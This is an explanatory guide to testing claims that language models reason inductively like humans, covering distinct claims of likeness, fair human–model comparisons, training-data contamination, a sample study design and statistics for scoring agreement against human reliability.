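# How to test claims that trained models reason inductively the way humans do

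## What it means to say that a model reasons inductively like a human

Inductive reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the evidence makes plausible but does not guarantee. Psychologists have run experiments on how people do this since the 1970s. Recently, researchers have given similar problems to language models. Many have concluded either that the models generalize from examples as people do or that they do not. These conclusions are hard to compare, partly because "as people do" can mean several things.

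### Induction, deduction and inductive bias

Suppose someone learns that cats have sesamoid bones (small bones inside tendons, such as the kneecap) and concludes that lions probably have them too. This inductive conclusion is sensible because cats and lions are close relatives, but it could be false even though the premise is true. A deductive conclusion, by contrast, must be true if its premises are. For example, if every member of the cat family has sesamoid bones, and lions belong to the cat family, then lions must have them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of research on how language models reason, likewise describes deductive conclusions as following necessarily from their premises and inductive ones as at most probable.

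Experiments on induction ask people how confident they are in a conclusion more often than whether an argument is valid. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, gives the example of an argument from "goldfish thrive in sunlight" to "tunas thrive in sunlight", whose strength people might rate on a scale. Heit also cites David Hume's 1748 argument that nobody can establish the validity of a method for drawing inductive inferences. Psychologists have mostly set Hume's problem aside and studied the inferences people actually make, which are quite systematic. But the problem still matters for testing models, because logic determines the correct answer only for deduction problems. The "correct" answer to an induction problem is usually the one the puzzle's designer had in mind or the one most people give, so the test already depends on human judgment.

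A little arithmetic shows why examples alone can never fix a generalization. Take three examples of a rule that turns one number into another: 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 9. Most people will say that the rule is squaring and that 4 becomes 16. Now consider the rule

n² + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

where c is any number at all. The added product is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3, so this rule fits the three examples exactly as well as squaring does. When n is 4 the product is 6, and the rule gives 16 + 6c, which is 22 if c is 1 and 10 if c is −1. With a suitable c the fourth answer can be anything. A fourth example would not help, because one more factor, (n − 4), restores the same freedom for the fifth.

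Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same examples equally well. Since the examples can't explain this preference, it must come from the learner. The term is neutral, because a learner without any bias could not generalize at all. People often generalize by similarity. If they learn that rabbits can catch a newly discovered disease, they more readily conclude that dogs can catch it than that bears can. A model's bias comes from its design, training data and training procedure. Asking whether a model reasons inductively like a human largely means asking whether its biases and human biases lead to the same conclusions about cases the examples don't cover.

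### What the models are, and where their examples come from

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the first and describe how developers train such models. Developers often begin with problems that have detailed, step-by-step solutions written by people, which teach the model the format. They then use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model so that its output earns a higher score. The score may come from a second network that imitates human rankings of solutions or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result.

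The intermediate text is the model's reasoning trace. The model takes its own trace as further input, so early steps can affect later ones. The trace reads much like a person thinking aloud, but it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Outsiders often cannot inspect the original trace, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine.

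A model can generalize from examples in two different settings. In the first, called in-context learning, the examples are in the prompt, and the model uses them to answer while its weights (the numerical settings that training produced) stay fixed. In the second, the examples are in the training data, and the model learns from them through changes to its weights. The second setting includes fine-tuning, which is further training, often on a much smaller and more specialized set of examples.

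Results about how a model generalizes from training need not hold for how it generalizes from a prompt, or vice versa. During training, an optimization algorithm makes a very large number of small adjustments over a vast body of text, and the resulting bias depends on that algorithm and on the network's design. In a prompt, a finished network processes perhaps three or four examples, with a bias that comes from its earlier training. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that generalizes from cats to lions in a prompt, as a person would, to do the same when it learns the fact about cats through fine-tuning. One study that Mondorf and Plank review, by Dutta and colleagues (2024), offers limited evidence of how training and the prompt interact. In LLaMA 2-7B, a small model from 2023, the earlier layers favored associations from training, then the network shifted abruptly toward the information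 in the prompt partway through. However, the study concerned deduction and did not compare what the model would infer in each setting.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish induction from training data from in-context learning. When Kempt and Lavie say that inductive reasoning comes easily to these models, they mean that a model can generalize from instances in its training data to the next case. Most psychological experiments state the premises in the question, so in-context learning is the closer counterpart. Even then, a model that says lions have sesamoid bones may have learned that fact in training rather than inferred it from the premises. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said that researchers do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot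 easily tell whether a problem is new to a model or close to something in its training data. Using an invented property that no text mentions avoids part of this problem.

### Four claims of different strength

Saying that a model reasons inductively like a human can mean at least four different things. Two studies in Mondorf and Plank's survey tested different claims, so both can be right even though their findings seem to conflict. Han and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's judgments came close to human judgments in property induction, where people judge, for example, whether something true of cats is also true of lions. Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that the rules GPT-4 and three other models from 2022 and 2023 inferred from data often differed a good deal from the rules people might produce.

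The accuracy claim is that a model solves induction problems as often as people do. A reliable difference in success rates would refute it, provided that both worked on the same problems with the same information. It is the easiest claim to test, but it is also a weak one. For example, people might typically solve eight of ten puzzles and fail the two that involve an intricate symmetry. A model might also solve eight, including those two, but fail two others that only require counting to three. The accuracy claim would be true because the scores are equal, even though the model and people find different puzzles hard.

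The response-pattern claim, that a model's judgments and errors vary across problems as people's do, rules out that mismatch. To refute it, a researcher would show that the model agrees with people, problem by problem, clearly less than people agree with one another. This comparison is necessary because people also differ, and a model shouldn't have to resemble them more closely than they resemble each other.

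The stronger process claim is that the model reaches its conclusions using the same kind of steps or representations as people. Even perfectly matching answers cannot establish this. Suppose two solvers must decide which numbers belong to a hidden set. Both accept 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and reject 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, but one is accepting prime numbers and the other is accepting odd numbers, so they disagree about 9. On the first ten numbers, the accuracy and response-pattern claims are true of the pair even though the process claim is false.

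Mitchell and her colleagues gave people and several reasoning models a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, in which the solver sees grids of colored cells change according to a rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on Mitchell's talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, describes one puzzle that people overwhelmingly took to be about horizontal and vertical orientation. OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that ignored orientation and did not describe the examples correctly, but happened to yield the right grid. Google's Gemini stated a rule about the numerical properties of the digits, which a person looking at colors could not have used. Evidence against a process claim typically shows that the model's answer depends on something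 that plays no part in the human solution, or that a change to the problem that doesn't affect people changes what the model does.

Finally, the generalization claim is that a model will extend what it has learned to new cases as people would. It fails if, on new cases picked before anyone has seen the model's answers, people largely agree with each other and the model answers differently. The generalization claim can be false even when the process claim is true. Suppose a person and a model both reason by similarity, extending a property from one animal to another to the degree that the two seem alike. They agree on how alike dogs, wolves, horses and cows are, so they reach the same conclusions about them. But the person groups whales with other mammals, while the model treats them as similar to sharks because the two appear in so many of the same sentences about the sea. The person and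 the model therefore reach different conclusions about whales.

People predict what others will do in an unfamiliar case partly by asking what they would do themselves. This works for a model only to the extent that it generalizes as people do. If the model resembles people only on the tested items, predictions about other cases can fail without warning.

The four claims differ in how much they assert, and each needs its own evidence because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a model could have the same order of difficulty across problems as people do but score lower on every problem. This would support a response-pattern claim about relative difficulty but contradict the accuracy claim. Shared generalization also does not require a shared process, since two people who multiply correctly by different methods will get the same products.

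### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the tester wants to measure. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished the two because someone can have the ability and still do badly on a test, or do well without having it. Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell illustrates each case with a student. One could solve the problem but freezes under pressure. The other has memorized a textbook solution without understanding the principle, and can't solve the problem once the teacher changes it slightly.

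Infants are the classic example of an ability that fails to show in behavior. Jean Piaget observed that before about nine months they do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he inferred that they do not understand that the toy still exists. Many later psychologists have argued that infants do understand this but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to retrieve it. Mitchell's essay reports similar cases in models. Hu and Frank (2024) found that several fairly small language models failed when asked outright whether a sentence was grammatical, although the probabilities they assigned to sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When Mitchell's group presented the ConceptARC puzzles as images, o3, Claude and Gemini did badly overall. But they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to draw the answer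 because they had misjudged the grid's dimensions, so a count of correct grids would have missed the successful induction.

Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is the best-known case of performance without competence. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and many scientists believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping. Mitchell compares this case to an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. The system could still do the task when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers.

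The accuracy claim and the response-pattern claim are about performance, while a process claim is about what produces it. A model can therefore score well without sharing the human process, or share it and score badly. A determined advocate can use this distinction to explain away any failure as a performance problem. The way to check such an explanation is to identify the suspected obstacle and remove it. If an infant fails a task because of limited memory, a version that needs less memory should let the infant show its understanding, and if it doesn't, memory doesn't explain the failure.

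### Who asserts the likeness and who disputes it

Mitchell is among the most prominent people who deny that current models reason as humans do. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, recorded in July 2026, she said that the way these systems learn and reason is "just really different from the way humans do it", despite all the human writing in their training data. She is mainly denying the process claim, and does not dispute that the models do remarkable things. In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that dealing with novelty takes analogy and something like a "world model", an internal picture of how things work, and that language models do not yet have that kind of capacity. Two months later, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, by combining two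 parts of mathematics in a way that had hardly been tried. Mitchell called such a combination creative, but said that nobody really knows how the model arrived at it.

Sébastien Bubeck, a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, which makes the model, told Quanta Magazine that in the same proof "the model is reasoning like a human would". He said that anyone could check this by reading the chain of thought that OpenAI had released, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts prepared with the help of another of its models. In the same essay, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University instead attributes the models' success to "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On his account, the chain of thought helps the model retrieve suitable text and need not record any steps of thought. Kempt and Lavie accept that the models reason,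 but think that they do so differently from people, and would rather ask whether the reasoning is "human-level" than whether it is "human-like".

Much of this dispute is indirect, because Bubeck cites a success, which is evidence of accuracy, and Mitchell could accept it without changing her view of the process. Her own experiments are also limited. They used models from 2025, and every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed conceded that negative findings may not apply to the newest systems. A geometry proof is not a good test of induction either. Finding one may well involve guessing from past cases which approach will work, but the finished proof is a deduction and doesn't show how the model would generalize from cats to lions.

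## Setting up a fair comparison between people and models

The most direct way to test whether a model reasons inductively like people is to give both the same problems and compare their answers. Making the conditions comparable takes some work. People usually get instructions, practice and feedback, while a model may get only the question, and this can make their answers differ even if they reason similarly. The model's training data may also have included the problems and the published human answers, so its answers can match people's even if it reasons differently.

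Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls a comparison "species-fair" when neither side's result depends on a limitation unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from reward already do the last of these when they reward adults with money and rats with water.

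### Which people

The "humans" in a paper are usually whoever took part, often students in a rich country. *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran's study of how people in different cultures think about plants and animals, reports that results from such groups often fail to hold elsewhere. For example, students extend a property more readily from a typical animal than from an odd one, and more readily from two dissimilar animals than from two similar ones. In other populations these effects are sometimes absent or take a different form. Expertise is one possible reason. The Itza' Maya of lowland Guatemala live off local plants and animals, and know their local species far better than American undergraduates know theirs. Someone with that knowledge may see a specific reason why two animals would share a disease, and so not need to rely on similarity.

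A model that lacks the students' pattern could therefore still resemble many people. The usual choice of sample can also make a model seem more human-like than it is. Atari, Xue and colleagues found in *Which Humans?* (2023) that the language models of the time performed cognitive tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance fell steeply with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). Researchers who claim that a model is human-like should specify which humans they mean, and the easiest way to check the claim is to test a second, different group of people.

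Models do not tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, but people do, and some paid participants click at random. Such inattention lowers measured human accuracy, so a mediocre model can seem to reach the human level. The usual remedy is to include a few questions with obvious answers and write a rule beforehand for excluding people who miss them. The resources people can use also matter, since even pen and paper can change the result of a reasoning test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

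Some comparisons test no people and score the model against the ideal answer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

### Which model, and how much it may compute

A product name can cover several versions that behave differently, so a report should give the exact version, the date and the settings. These settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the amount of computation allowed before the answer.

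Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the second setting with Huginn-0125, an experimental model from 2025 that can repeat its internal computation many times before it produces a word. In one problem, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars, and the model must fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", but with more computation and no other change it favored "glow sticks", which is correct. A reasoning model's failure is likewise weak evidence if the model was allowed little computation, and a comparison with people who had no time limit should not impose one on the model.

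### Instructions and practice

Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", where the final verb must agree with a distant noun. People did better, and in 2022 the researchers concluded that models of this type could not handle such nesting the way people do. However, the people had been given instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had been given none (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Lampinen (2023) gave Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, several example sentences before each test sentence, and it then did better than the people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, despite their training.

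Example sentences in a grammar test show the model what the task is, but the examples in an induction test are also the evidence for the rule. Practice problems for an induction test should therefore follow a different rule from the test problems, and people and models should get the same practice problems.

A model can also seem humanlike because it misunderstood the instructions. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, the solver sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter n places earlier. An early study found that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, did badly when n was 2 or 3, and concluded that it had a humanlike memory limit of about three items. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models made errors consistent with doing the task for a different n. These models were comparing the wrong letters, so their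 resemblance to human memory was accidental.

People can ask what a question means, while models seldom signal confusion, so both should take a short comprehension quiz. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychological experiments, stores such quizzes in the same records that generate the trials for people and models. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) instead gave vision models step-by-step instructions with every picture, to stand in for the human learning phase. This keeps the model on task, but it also means the model doesn't have to remember the rules, whereas the people may have had to.

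### The form of the problem and of the answer

Rewriting a human task as text can change what it measures. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks for 54 models with downloadable weights. One was digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits from memory, but the models could still see the list. On nine-digit lists, the models scored 75% and people 33%. This difference isn't evidence about memory, because a person who could see the digits would copy them. On three-digit lists that had to be repeated backward, the models scored 61% and people 96%. The visible list can't explain this second gap, because it should have helped the models.

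Restricting the answers can also create a difference between people and models. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has to choose from a fixed list of labels. It labels certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, which looks bizarre to anyone who sees only bars and swirls. Zhou and Firestone restricted people's answers in a similar way by showing them each image with the network's label and one or more others drawn at random. People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. As Firestone notes, they only had to think that no other label fit better, not that the image was a crossword puzzle.

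Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the way of collecting answers matters. An auxiliary demand is a difficulty that a task adds to the ability it is meant to measure. One of their tasks was an induction puzzle, a grid of bracketed digits with the last cell missing:

[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [?]

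The middle digit stays the same along each row, while the first digits and the last digits are each rearranged from row to row, so the missing cell is [8 2 3]. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. They had the models write the missing digits, and they also compared the probabilities the models assigned to a set of possible answers. Comparing probabilities gave better scores, especially for smaller models. A study that used only written answers would therefore have exaggerated the difference between small and large models.

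Part of any such advantage may come from guessing, since a solver who knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. But guessing doesn't obviously explain the grammar result described earlier, because both ways of testing gave two options. The advantage of using probabilities also shrank with model size in that domain. In a fourth domain, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the relation to model size was not statistically significant. When comparing models with people, it is safest to collect answers from both in the same form, then repeat the test in a second form to see whether the conclusion holds.

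### How many runs

A hundred answers from one model show how much that model's output varies, whereas answers from a hundred people show how much individuals differ. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise but provide no information about other models. Related models are not fully independent, so Hou and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, such as all the Llama models together.

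Researchers should also vary details that shouldn't matter. Hu and Frank, for example, asked models to pick the more grammatical of two sentences. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a model that always answers "1" would otherwise look competent whenever the right sentence came first.

### Telling a performance limit from a missing ability

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers doubt a model's successes more readily than its failures. One bias, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability. A second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike the human one can still add. In terms of the four claims, an unfamiliar procedure is evidence against the process claim, but it does not show that the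 model cannot reason inductively.

The opposite error is to excuse every failure. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a programming language. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, though they grant that people also have to track steps along the reordered alphabet. But following an unfamiliar order might be just what a general ability to see analogies consists of.

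An excuse for low scores should therefore come with a prediction that can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, numbering the letters of the new alphabet should bring the scores back up, since this helps with counting without revealing the analogy. If the scores stay low, counting was not the main problem. The errors can also provide evidence, as in the n-back task, where the misunderstanding predicted which letters the models would wrongly accept.

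Some differences between people and models remain when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. Firestone argues that an unfair test doesn't explain this failure. The experimenters had ruled out poor visual acuity, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. The task wasn't peculiarly human, since ducklings and insects can do similar ones. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. These were small networks of an older kind, so the finding doesn't carry over to current models, but it shows that a negative conclusion about a model can be well supported.

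### When the model has already seen the experiment

Psychologists' published materials end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could accurately recall items, had learned how the questionnaires were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. A model trained on descriptions of a famous induction experiment might reproduce the human pattern without sharing the bias that produces it in people.

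Detecting contamination is difficult. One method searches the training text for word sequences from the test, but it misses items whose wording has been changed slightly. It also requires access to the training data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) checked GPT-2 using a public imitation of its training data because the original was undisclosed.

Another test for memorization asks the model to pick an original text from among altered copies. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna this test with published descriptions of places and with descriptions that nobody had ever published. The model picked the original on 47.2% of items in both sets, where chance was 25%. It apparently preferred the unaltered text for its style. Without the unpublished descriptions as a control, the paper would have wrongly concluded that the model remembered the published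 ones.

It is usually better to prevent a model from recalling relevant material from its training than to try to detect that recall afterwards. If a test uses an invented property, the model may still remember that people usually extend properties from cats to lions. Newly generated puzzles prevent the model from recalling particular answers, but it can still recall the puzzle type and published findings about it. A cipher, which systematically replaces the letters of a text, hides the source of real material while keeping its structure. It also makes the text strange, so any people in the comparison should work with the enciphered version too.

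### What blocking recall changed in one study

Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, show how important these precautions are. They gave three models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. Linguists do this sort of induction in the field. The test covered 195 languages, and the correct answers came from Grambank, a database of expert descriptions.

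The models often identified the language without being told its name. From 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6 identified 59% of the languages, Gemma 4 identified 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. Qwen and Gemma were nearly six points more accurate when they saw the sentences than when they were given only the language's name. But with up to 128 pairs, shuffling the sentences so that the translations no longer matched changed these two models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points, though it should have badly confused someone working out the grammar from the translations. The models still quoted sentences as evidence in most of their answers, including when the translations were wrong.

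The researchers then enciphered the languages written in Latin script. Accented letters still gave some languages away when only the alphabet was rearranged, so the cipher replaced the accents too. Gemma could no longer identify any of the languages, and Qwen could identify almost none. The translations now mattered. With 128 pairs, shuffling them lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1.

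Much of this apparent induction was another shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages, the models' answers moved toward the grammar of whichever language they were shown. With translations into Japanese, which puts its verbs last, Gemma wrongly classified 74% of the languages that do not put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. English translations had seemed informative partly because the correct answer matches English grammar on 62% of the questions.

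On 24 languages that none of the models could identify, neither Gemma nor Qwen did better than a rule that always gives the most common answer among the world's languages. The sample sentences may not show some of the features, so this result doesn't prove that the models are incapable of such induction. Both are mid-sized models, with about 30 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. No people took the test, so the study doesn't show how closely the models' reasoning resembles people's. It does show that the models' scores on recognizable languages, which were well above that rule's, were poor evidence of induction.

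### A design for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular model shares one human inductive bias. Each problem introduces an invented word with three examples, such as:

K K T, K K M and K K R are blicks. Which is also a blick, P P S or K R S?

The examples fit two rules, "the first two letters match" and "the first letter is K". The rules are equally narrow because each allows 100 three-letter strings from a ten-letter alphabet. The choice between P P S, which fits only the first rule, and K R S, which fits only the second, therefore shows a preference that the examples don't determine.

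Every solver gets 24 ambiguous problems like this one and 24 control problems, in random order and without feedback. In half of the controls only the matching rule fits (K K T, M M R, P P L), and in the other half only the first-letter rule does (K T R, K M P, K R L). The controls test whether a solver can find each rule at all. Spaces between the letters help the model read them separately. A program generates new strings and words just before testing, and nobody posts them online until testing is over.

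Two groups of 60 adults take part, one of American students and one of working adults in another country, all fluent in English. They read the same instructions as the model and do the same four practice problems on an unrelated rule. They have no time limit, and the examples stay on the screen. The researcher records the model's version and settings, then runs 120 sessions, one for each participant, with the problems in the order that participant saw them. In half of the sessions for each group, the researcher reverses the two options. In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model what most people would choose. If it predicts the human preference correctly, its own choices could match people's because it is imitating them.

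Before collecting any data, the researcher registers the prediction that the model's rate of choosing the matching rule on ambiguous problems will be within 15 percentage points of each human group's rate. If individuals' rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for 60 people has a standard error of 30/√60, or about 4 points, and a 95% margin of about 8, which is precise enough to test the prediction. The prediction holds if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within 15 points and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

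The prediction applies only if the students and the model both get at least 90% of each kind of control right. Suppose the students choose the matching rule 70% of the time and the model chooses it 35% of the time. If the model passes the controls, it can find both rules and has a different bias from the students. If it gets only 55% of the matching-rule controls right, it may be unable to detect repeated letters, and the researcher should first ask it directly whether the first two letters of P P S are the same.

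## Scoring agreement against the agreement among people

Several common measures capture how similar a model's answers are to people's answers on the same problems. Each leaves something out, so they can give different results on the same data. All of them are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score against other people.

### Accuracy and shared errors

Accuracy is the share of problems a solver gets right. It tests only the accuracy claim, and it needs an answer key, which many induction tasks lack. It also doesn't show which problems the solver got right. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gives an example from document search rather than induction. People and AI models answered questions by searching a collection of 800 PDF documents. With the same search tool, people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each got 82.2% right. But on 107 questions only one of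 them was right, people on 54 and the model on 53.

Error consistency is how far two solvers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The qualification matters because two good solvers will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose a person and a model each solve 80 of 100 puzzles. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the puzzles and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement is 0.68. Now suppose they actually agree on 78 puzzles. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, compares the two figures:

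κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is 1 if the two solvers succeed and fail on exactly the same puzzles, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. In this example both fail on 9 puzzles, where chance predicts 4. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* how to interpret kappa when the solvers are equally accurate. A kappa of 0.31 is what would result if the model copied the person's success or failure on 31% of the puzzles and did the rest independently. In the document search, kappa was 0.24 between people and Gemini, and about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy.

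Kappa is harder to interpret when one solver is more accurate than the other. If the person solves 80% of the puzzles and the model 95%, their results must differ on at least 15%. Kappa then can't exceed about 0.35, even if the person also missed every puzzle the model missed. If the model solves everything, kappa is 0 however many the person solves. A test that is easy for a strong model therefore can't show whether its errors are humanlike. Klein and colleagues suggest using tests on which solvers get about 75% right, and no more than 90%.

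They also suggest at least 1,000 trials per solver, because kappa is imprecise in small samples. For the 100 puzzles above, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.5. A researcher can estimate such an interval by bootstrapping, which involves drawing 100 puzzles at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa. After the researcher has done this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the kappa values gives the interval.

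When many people have tried each item, researchers can instead check whether people and models find the same items difficult. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) did this with 160 problems that asked for the most plausible explanation, using a group of models that included DeepSeek-R1. After adjusting for prompt length, the share of models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 48.7% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on items that at least three quarters solved.

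This is good evidence for a response-pattern claim about relative difficulty. The paper goes further and takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning, since models that had memorized the answers should have scored almost perfectly. The errors do count against wholesale memorization. But some items may give too little information to settle the answer, which would make them hard by any method.

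### How the measure came into use in vision research

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. It is based on kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. In the main experiments, ten people and a set of networks sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures were outlines or silhouettes, and 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

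On the shape-and-texture pictures, where a correct answer named the shape, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, although CORnet-S was modeled on the primate visual system and at the time led a benchmark of similarity to the brain. The two networks agreed far more with each other, with a kappa of 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies.

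The gap between 0.33 and 0.07 is partly due to the large difference in accuracy. People named the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. With those accuracies, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12, so ResNet-50 reached more than half of the possible maximum. The network did behave very differently from people, since it mostly relied on texture, but most of that difference was already visible in its accuracy. Kappa rose to 0.20 for a network trained to rely on shape.

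Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a larger experiment from 2021 that compared 52 networks with people. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. But each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, so the data were not enough to tell which of two similarly ranked networks was more humanlike.

High error consistency would not prove that two solvers use the same process, since different processes can produce the same answers. Very low consistency can count against a shared process, but only if both solvers make a fair number of errors and are about equally accurate.

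### Judgments without a right answer

For questions without an answer key, such as how likely lions are to share a property with cats, researchers usually average the human and model ratings of each item separately, then correlate the two sets of averages across items. The square of this correlation, R², runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

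Suppose people rate four arguments at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 on average, while a model rates them at 60, 65, 70 and 75. R² is 1 because the order and relative spacing are the same, even though the model rates the weakest argument three times as high as people do. A model that rated the arguments at 80, 60, 40 and 20 would also get an R² of 1, so researchers should check that the correlation is positive before they square it. R² can support the claim that a model and people rate the same arguments as stronger or weaker, but not that they rate them as equally strong.

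Averages also hide disagreement. If half of the participants rate an argument at 0 and half at 100, a model that always answers 50 matches their average, although no person gave that answer. Researchers detect this by measuring the distance between the model's full distribution of answers and the participants' distribution.

For ratings on a scale, a common choice is the Earth Mover's Distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. In the example, every one of the model's answers would have to move 50 points, so the distance is half the length of the scale. Unordered options, such as "the ball" and "the switch", have no such spacing. For these, researchers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution, P and Q, with M, the average of the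 two:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over the options. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If people split evenly between two options and the model always picks the first, M assigns the options probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.31.

A small distance supports a more demanding response-pattern claim, that the model's answers are distributed like a population's. But someone who is cautious about one argument may well be cautious about the next, and because both distances treat every item separately, they do not test whether a model is consistent in this way.

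### The human ceiling

A model's R² of 0.50 against human ratings is excellent if a second group of people would score 0.55 against the same ratings, but mediocre if that group would score 0.93. The agreement between one group of people and another is the human ceiling. Researchers rarely have two groups, so they usually estimate the ceiling by randomly splitting one group in half, averaging each half's ratings of every item, and correlating the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits and average the results.

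The resulting correlation, r, is too low, because each half has only half as many people and its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates what the correlation between two full-sized samples would be:

corrected reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.6, for example, the corrected figure is 0.75. The formula follows from treating each average as a true value plus random noise. Let q be the noise variance in the full sample's averages divided by the variance of the true values. Halving the number of people doubles the noise variance, so the two halves correlate at 1/(1 + 2q), whereas two full samples would correlate at 1/(1 + q). Substituting the first expression for r in the formula gives the second.

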